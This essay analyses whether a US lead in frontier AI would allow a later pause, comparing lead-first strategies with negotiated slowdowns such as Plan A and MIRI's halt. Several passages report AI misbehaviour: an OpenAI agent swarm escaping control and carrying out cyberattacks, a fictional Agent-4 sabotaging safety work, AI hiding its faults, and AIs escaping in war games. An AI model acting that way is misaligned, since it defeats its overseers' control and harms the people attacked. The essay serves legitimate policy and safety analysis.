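# Would concentrating frontier AI development in one country make a later pause or slowdown possible?

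## What the question is and why it matters where AI is built

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do this work, nearly all in the United States or China. Since 2023 many researchers, and recently the heads of some of those companies, have argued that the work should slow down so that safety research can keep up. But a slowdown in one country does not by itself slow development elsewhere, so the debate about pace has become a debate about where AI is built. Some people think the United States can risk slowing down only if it is far ahead of China. Others think no lead is large enough and the two countries have to slow down together. Still others want the leading country to stay ahead and not slow down at all.

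### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A developer makes a model by training it, which means running an enormous computation over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips at once. Training a leading model now takes more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Developers use the same kinds of chip for experiments before training and to run the finished model for its users afterwards, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. *Compute* is the usual word for the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw.

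Most of the world can't afford the compute needed for frontier AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little hardware, and Epoch AI lists them as tenants of the big cloud companies.

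The models come from the same few places. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Companies produced 87 of that year's notable models and universities produced one. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. The "notable" category includes historically important and much-cited models, so these counts probably overstate how many developers work at the frontier. In August 2026 Poleg, using Epoch AI's database, found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute behind frontier models. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%.

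Frontier AI needs so much equipment that governments have some say over where it is built. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that rival countries can probably see a good deal of each other's large AI projects as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips. A government with influence over that supply chain can hold a rival back with *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* names such controls among the forces that shape who can build the most advanced systems.

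A government can also act at home by capping the compute that any company may put into one model. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes this as a speed limit, but notes that it is weakened because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the compute.

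### What a slowdown would stop, and what it is for

A *pause* stops work that makes frontier AI more capable but allows safety research and the use of existing models to continue. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause that would have left ChatGPT available but stopped the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months.

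A *slowdown*, or *pacing*, is continued progress held deliberately below the fastest possible speed, for example by a ceiling on training compute that rises a little each year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants a slower pace. Holding a finished model back for more safety tests is neither a pause nor a slowdown if the company keeps building its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about some of the rules now under discussion in the United States.

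*Unilateral restraint* is a pause or slowdown that one country adopts without a matching commitment from its rivals, for example if the United States capped training runs and China did not.

Two common measures of how far a follower trails a leader are easy to confuse. The *lead* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stood still. It equals the lead divided by the follower's speed, expressed as a multiple of the leader's old speed. If the lead is six months, a follower moving at the leader's old speed catches up in six months. A follower that can manage only half that speed on its own needs twelve months, and one moving at 1.5 times that speed needs four.

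A follower's speed would probably change once the leader stopped. Part of its progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's ideas, models and published work. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind, and estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If the leader stopped, it would no longer provide that help. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, could instead speed the follower up. 80,000 Hours argues that if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, a developer that paused for a month might lose several months of progress relative to that rival.

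Barnett and Scher list four dangers of advanced AI: people could lose control of it, malicious or careless people could misuse it (to make biological weapons, for instance), great powers could go to war over it, and it could lock in harmful conditions such as a lasting global dictatorship. Others add mass unemployment. Supporters of a slowdown want time for research into making AI systems behave as intended, and for governments and the public to decide what they will allow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if a democracy slowed down and let an authoritarian rival overtake it, the danger of dictatorship might increase. This is much of the reason why it matters where AI is built.

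### Why a country hesitates to slow down alone

In its simplest form the problem involves two countries, each with two choices.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | Both gain time for safety work | China may overtake the United States |
| **United States races** | The American lead grows | Neither country gains time |

A country that slows AI development may find that its rival does not. If both countries fear this, neither slows, although both might have preferred to slow together. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes an essay in which Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

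Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma may be too strong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a country certain of its rival's restraint would be tempted to cheat. In a milder game, which theorists call a stag hunt, each side would gladly hold back if it could be sure the other would too, and races only because it is unsure. Which game describes AI depends on what a country expects to gain by finishing first. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) held that nobody wins by developing a powerful system that may prove uncontrollable. President Trump's view in September 2026, as CBS News reported it, was that whoever wins AI wins. If the Institute is right, reliable information about the rival would be most of what a joint slowdown requires. If Trump is right, an agreement would also need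 some way to deter cheating.

Companies face the same problem with each other. While one holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A government can solve this problem within its own country by imposing one rule on every company, but no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

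That leaves two ways to slow down without being overtaken. The leader can slow down alone if it is far enough ahead to still be in front when it speeds up again. ChinaTalk argues that the United States is closer to this position than many people think and may not need an agreement with China to regulate. Or the rival can slow down too, on terms that each side can check. The nonprofit AI Futures Project proposes a "verified slowdown" of this kind in Plan A, as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. Senior American officials have publicly taken a third position, which is not to slow down. Some people combine these positions. Amodei, for example, wants the democracies to keep as large a lead as they can and also to seek coordination with China.

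### What "concentration" can mean

People use "concentrating frontier AI in one place" to describe three different situations. In the most literal one, a single country holds most of the compute and builds the best models, as the United States roughly does now. That country's companies can still compete hard with one another, as US companies currently do.

Often, however, writers mean a bloc of allies. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 refers to "America and its allies" and to a lead in compute held by democracies in general. This arguably describes the source of the American lead more accurately, since the United States depends on a foundry in Taiwan for its best chips. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but Stanford HAI still describes the world's AI hardware supply as dependent on the Taiwanese plant. Other governments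 therefore have some control over an American lead.

Concentration can also mean a single project inside one country. Barnett and Scher examine a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. They expect such a project to limit misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous systems, but they rate its risks of lost control, war and harmful lock-in as high. The United States could pull further ahead of China without merging its AI companies, and merging them would not necessarily increase its lead. The lead that might make a later pause possible is one country's or bloc's lead over others, so the number of projects inside the leading country matters mainly because one project may be easier to stop than five.

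### From the 2023 letter to the end of 2026

The open letter of March 2023, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Within days, the Future of Life Institute responded to the concern that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This defence relied on the size of the leaders' lead, although the letter asked everybody to stop. (With a lead of seven months, a six-month halt would now use up most of the margin if the follower kept the leader's old speed.) No pause followed. In 2025 a broader group of signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be built safely, as the Center for AI Safety recorded.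 In 2026 people inside the industry raised the subject again. An Anthropic report on recursive self-improvement, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test frontier models before release, according to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and on 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the company's conduct. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared three days later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed it, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments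 announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models for a time, and Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January 2027, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong declined to follow, and that one of them, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told the audience that "development is paramount".

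## The case for building a lead first and slowing down later

Some supporters of a slowdown think that the United States should get further ahead of China before it slows down. They agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Their argument is about timing, and put together from several writers it runs like this:

1. The most dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, but developers will probably build them within a few years.
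2. Safety research is most useful shortly before that point, when researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones.
3. A leading country can stop for about as long as its catch-up time before a rival overtakes it.
4. A slowdown is easier to arrange among a few parties than among many, and easiest if one government has authority over all of them.
5. So the leading country should widen its lead now and spend it later, when a slowdown will do the most good.

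Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but a slower pace makes sense today. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their risks, he writes, was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that escaped OpenAI's control last summer could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) across the whole internet.

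A country can widen its lead by holding its rival back or by moving faster itself. Of the two, only the second brings the dangerous stage closer, which defeats much of the purpose of building a lead. In June 2026 Amodei grouped export controls with transparency laws as policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep a later slowdown possible. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a Washington debate in which people are considering both ways of widening the gap, including using AI to speed up American AI research.

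### How a margin over rivals affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show why a lead might make a developer more careful. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

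Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to try to win if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

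With a margin of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the margin or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%. A policy to widen the lead would leave the chance of disaster at 70% if it doubled both the margin and the enmity, and export controls could plausibly raise both.

The number of teams matters too. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on knowing how far ahead one is.

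The model describes a single race with fixed capabilities, so it doesn't cover a leader that pauses and restarts or a follower that learns from the leader. But it does show that what matters is a company's lead over its nearest rival, which discussions of national leads tend to obscure. For a leading American company, the nearest rival is usually another American company, so a seven-month lead over China would not make it any more careful unless the American companies also stopped racing each other.

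Four versions of the strategy use the lead in different ways.

| Version | What the leader does | What it needs from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Slack for regulation | Accepts safety rules that raise costs a little | A margin larger than the cost of the rules |
| Timed pause | Stops on the edge of dangerous capability | Enough months for the safety work, and a good estimate of how many there are |
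| Fewer parties | Denies its rival chips, then slows by agreement among its own companies | A gap so wide that the rival's consent is unnecessary |
| Slower pace | Slows down but stays in front | A lead that does not run out |

### Slack for regulation

Scott Alexander calculated the cost of safety rules in a November 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. He thinks this gives it a lead of one to two years, or half to one full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation).

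He compares this with the cost of the rules then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a big company to do the same, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expects GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and added complexity would raise the true figure to about 1%. A second round of rules, with outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%, and the combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold.

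The loss is even smaller when converted into time. If ten times the compute is worth 12 to 24 months, and equal proportional increases in compute are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% cost sets the United States back three to six days. Alexander also considers the case where his estimate is too low by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Ten rules costing 10% each would reduce the advantage to about fourfold and use up roughly two-fifths of the lead, or five to ten months. He accepts that costs on this scale could tip a close race, but argues that chip exports matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold.

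This arithmetic supports ordinary regulation but gives little support to a long pause. A 2% rule slightly reduces the leader's compute while the leader keeps working. During a one-year pause, a follower moving at the leader's old speed would erase between half and all of Alexander's estimated lead. The leader's position is probably worse than that, because the American compute advantage has produced a shorter lead than he assumes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that advantage at about sixteenfold but finds Chinese models only six and a half months behind. Alexander does not claim that the United States could safely stop alone, and he points out that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one.

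### A pause at the critical moment

Two years earlier, Alexander had described a more ambitious use of a lead in *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate among people who worried about AI but disagreed about pausing it. Hardly anyone in the debate defended a simple six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward when it ended ("compute overhang"), and China would be six months closer to catching up.

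The "surgical pause" was an attempt to do better by choosing when to pause and for how long. The pause would start just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and last slightly less time than the lead. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, Alexander writes, the right length seems to be 1.9999 years. He concedes that people may not know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters suggested being very conservative about both, which presumably means stopping earlier and restarting earlier than the best estimates suggest.

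Another reason not to use the whole lead is that a leader that pauses until its rival has almost caught up must restart with almost no margin, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with no margin takes no precautions. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, said that political pressure to lift a pause grows as developers elsewhere catch up, making a gradual restart difficult. A surgical pause would therefore have to end with much of the lead intact, or else produce safety methods that slow development so little that the leader could keep using them in a close race.

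*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a late slowdown might go. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI system called Agent-4 for its research. In 2027 its staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. In one of two endings, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off, goes back to older models and trains a more transparent system, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Meanwhile the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and move most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

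By December OpenBrain has lost its lead in models but has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China fears that it will fall behind for good and wants both sides to slow down. *AI 2027* is a forecast in story form and does not recommend everything that happens in this ending, although it does favor slowing down. The story can't show that events would go this way, but it illustrates the difference between a lead in models and a lead in compute, which are often conflated. A lead in models lasts only until rivals catch up, whereas a lead in compute survives a pause because the chips are still there when work resumes. If AI systems are doing the research by then, chips largely determine who moves faster. A country that expects to pause would therefore benefit more from a large advantage in compute than from models that are a few months ahead.

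### Leaving only a few companies to agree

In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the pace of AI in Davos. Hassabis thought a somewhat slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass humans at everything within perhaps one or two years, and wished it would take the five to ten years Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he answered that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". But he said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work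 that out.

In this argument, if China had too few chips to compete, only a few American companies would have to agree to a slowdown, and the American government could impose one if they failed to agree. Amodei had hinted at the same idea in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that his worry about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed".

The Davos version requires a larger lead than any other. With a seven-month lead, China's participation would still matter, because a rival seven months behind can overtake a leader that stops for a year. The gap would have to be wide enough that the American companies could slow down for as long as they needed without considering China. The Davos version also assumes that the companies would reach an agreement once China was no longer a concern. There are more than two of them, and Amodei acknowledges in his September essay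 that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The confidence he expressed in Davos rests on personal trust between two executives, which is a weak basis for a policy that has to bind their competitors and successors.

### A slower pace with a standing lead

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives China a larger role. It proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The companies would keep training models throughout. The lead matters in the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, and that Chinese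 projects will overtake them if they slow down by more. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". His wording drew a rebuke from China's Foreign Ministry, CBS News reported.

The size of the lead limits a slowdown just as it limits a pause. Suppose American companies reach some dangerous capability 12 months later than they would have at full speed, whether because they stopped for a year or because they worked more slowly throughout. If China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, it gets there five months before them. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is more than the seven-month average lead and more than the roughly nine months ChinaTalk estimates after allowing for unreleased American models. His plan therefore works only if the lead grows or China slows down as well.

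He wants both a wider lead and a slowdown. To widen the lead, he wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with smuggling, the remote use of data centres abroad, the theft of models and unauthorised distillation. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. This timeline fits badly with his view of the danger. If a swarm of AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, much of the extra lead would come after the point when he most wants to slow down.

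Amodei thinks a wider lead would also give both countries more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, and perhaps move on to a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad agreement to slow overall progress would be much harder because each side would have an enormous incentive to break it.

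The main weakness of a standing lead is that nobody has said how large it has to be. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that more is always better. Unlike a timed pause, which has a natural moment for using the lead when dangerous AI is about to arrive, a standing lead has no obvious point at which to slow down, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead should be in. Amodei fears that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones, but drones depend on factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as on models. A lead on benchmarks might therefore be too small to prevent such dominance, or larger than necessary.

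### Whether the lead has to come first

Whether a country can accept the risk of slowing down depends on more than the size of its lead. Zach Stein-Perlman lists the other factors in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*. The first is how much a rule would slow the United States relative to other countries. That depends on whether leading companies already do what the rule requires, whether other countries would copy it, and how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. The second is how bad the relative loss would be, which depends on how quickly China could catch up using the chips it can get, how much safer American developers are than Chinese ones, and whether an American company could escape the rule by moving abroad.

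Stein-Perlman also asked whether a country that uses up its lead on an early rule might have none left for a better one. The United States might also repeal the rule as its lead shrinks, in which case the delay would have achieved little. He guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading companies much, and should instead slow foreign progress and adopt measures that don't affect speed, such as incident reporting. He would change his mind if foreign developers turned out to be further behind than he thought, or if the leading companies turned out to be less safe relative to their rivals. The agent attacks of summer 2026 are some evidence about the leading companies' safety, but not about how Chinese developers compare.

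China's dependence on American progress, one of the items on his list, later became an argument for slowing down without first building a bigger lead. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. *America First*, an essay published in August, questioned whether the effort had to be international. It argued that if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, slowing American development would also slow China's, without a treaty.

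*America First* acknowledges that this is speculation and offers little evidence beyond a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of what went into a Chinese model, Kimi K3. It proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. ChinaTalk has since made a more careful case. It cites an IFP estimate that America's compute advantage should give it a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts that lead in half. ChinaTalk concludes from this that limits on American developers' compute or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

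If that is right, some slowdown is possible now. But China can lose the benefit of copying American models only once, so supporters of a lead can't count that loss both as extending the lead now and as slowing China during a later American slowdown. Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead today, but Chinese companies would then no longer rely on American models, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. Allowing distillation to continue would keep those companies dependent on American models, but the lead would stay short.

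### What the case assumes

Even a small lead is enough to absorb small regulatory costs, and the case for doing so is strong. A real slowdown requires much more. Somebody has to recognise the dangerous stage before it has passed, and act on evidence that may be unclear. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 is still circumstantial when the committee votes, and much of the pressure to slow down comes from a leaked memo and public anger. American companies also have to slow down together, because their closest competitors are each other. Finally, the government has to be willing to use up the lead it spent years building, even though the fear of China that justified building it will remain.

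The effort to get ahead must also not make the danger worse. It would do so if the United States widened its lead by speeding up its own AI research. It would also do so if China saw the gap growing and decided to act before it was too late, which Bauschard considers a real possibility.

Finally, researchers have to learn to control advanced AI before the lead runs out, so that the leader can continue development safely. If they don't, the leader faces the same choice as before with a smaller lead, and it can slow down further only if China agrees to slow down too.

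## The case for negotiating with rivals

Advocates of an agreement with China think that any slowdown long enough to make advanced AI safe would outlast the American lead. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Learning to control AI that is smarter than people will probably take years.
2. A lead of several months pays for a pause of several months.
3. Trying to widen the lead speeds up development and alarms the rival.
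4. If any country loses control of such an AI, every country suffers.
5. The United States and China would therefore each do better if both held back than if both raced.
6. A pause that only one country keeps has to end when its rival catches up, but a pause that both keep can last for years.

The case for negotiating depends heavily on how long a pause would have to last. If three months were enough, the United States could pause alone and would have much less need of a treaty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, says the safety work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without AI help might not finish it in ten. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to redo a training run with a different design. A capable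 AI might also hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so good test results would not prove that it was safe.

On the third step, Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made an agreement less likely. His main worry is smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove it is keeping a promise, even if it wants to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them, so his objection is more to poorly enforced controls than to having a lead.

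AI differs most from nuclear weapons at the fourth step. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, but Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI more likely than not would under present conditions.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story, and the group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do anything like it.

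*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes a scenario in which developers are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American president offers China a deal in 2029. Both countries declare their AI chips and open their data centres to inspection. Developers everywhere stop training new models while the governments negotiate. When training resumes, both countries follow the same limit on AI capability, which they raise together in the early 2030s. Around 2035 they pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use huge numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. In 2040, once they are confident that they have solved it, they let AI advance to superintelligence. If they haven't solved it by then, they can extend the pause.

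This is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. In the story, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, and a few years later only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives two reasons in *Introducing Plan A* why the two countries don't simply stop. The first is that arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its part in New START, a nuclear treaty, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The second is that either country might hide a few chips and make slow progress in secret, and a dangerous AI would need less and less hardware as technology improves. The plan therefore aims to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

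Besides slowing the pace, the agreement requires companies to publish how they design and train their models, so that companies in several countries can catch up with the frontier. They don't have to publish the finished models, and their customers' conversations stay private. The agreement also lets each country destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal, so that neither can use them to race if the deal collapses. One option is to make chips that need a regular code from the rival to keep working. Another is for the United States to build its data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

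### Why the authors reject a dominant project

Openness would give China the methods behind American models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this because they think an overwhelming lead is dangerous whoever holds it. Once AI systems do the research, a six-month lead could become an enormous gap in ability, and whoever controls the best systems could overpower everyone else. That might be a company or a president, so the United States could beat China and still cease to be a democracy. If the research were secret, nobody outside the developer would know what loyalties it had built into its AI.

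The leader would also have a reason to use its power quickly, before others caught up. Its rivals could anticipate this and might risk a war to prevent it. If progress were slower and methods were public, a six-month lead would matter much less.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. That is true, but its compute lead over China would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI compute in the scenario falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, and China's rises from 8% to 20%.

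The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Governments in these games sometimes agree to shut AI down, but usually after an AI has already escaped control. About ten games began with the United States and China having agreed in principle to something like Plan A. Those went much better on average, although a few still ended badly. This is some evidence that the plan would help if both governments wanted it, but not that they will want it.

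### Objections to Plan A

One objection is that China may see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead but notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, many kinds of drones and electricity production. A confident, rising China might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, America would therefore become more interested in a deal as China became less so.

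The reply is reasonable, but an agreement needs both countries to want it at the same time. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one, because it is ahead. An American lead may therefore make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing.

The United States and China may also struggle to agree on terms. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses critics who think China would accept equality with the United States but not a permanent second place, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If the critics are right, Mowshowitz thinks, there is probably no deal both countries would sign. But he adds that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive. Kokotajlo's example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable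 until Hitler invaded.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi agrees. Countries that could wreck each other's economies would presumably want clearer rules before signing. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. The essay's privacy objection, that governments could inspect most uses of AI in a world where people used it for almost everything, is harder to dismiss. The author replied that a secret race would concentrate power even more.

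Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, worries about what happens if the deal fails. Plan A restrains software but lets countries keep building data centres. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, self-improvement that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

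The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. Fear of retaliation stops a country from using nuclear weapons first, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since the country would lose its own data centres in return. Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly, although he is unsure which is safer and thinks the plan's basic logic is sound. Kokotajlo would be happy with a version like that but prefers the original, because algorithms, unlike data centres, can't be destroyed once they exist, and because plentiful compute would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

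### Halting instead of slowing down

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without a risk of catastrophe. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher proposed an international body to monitor developers and enforce the bans.

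Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's technological lead in AI. How much this sacrifices depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that if anyone builds it with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If so, a lead is worth very little, but if the leader could probably keep control of superintelligence, the United States would be giving up something valuable. In May 2025, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher judged that light regulation, an American national project and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI all carried an unacceptable risk, and that only an internationally agreed halt did not.

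Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a full halt but doubts that it would last. A new president might cancel it, and the world would then return to racing without having learned much about alignment. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI worries about Plan A because he expects people working on alignment with AI help to settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether. The choice between a full halt and Plan A depends largely on whether a treaty is likely to fail before researchers can solve alignment.

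### When a moratorium suits both countries

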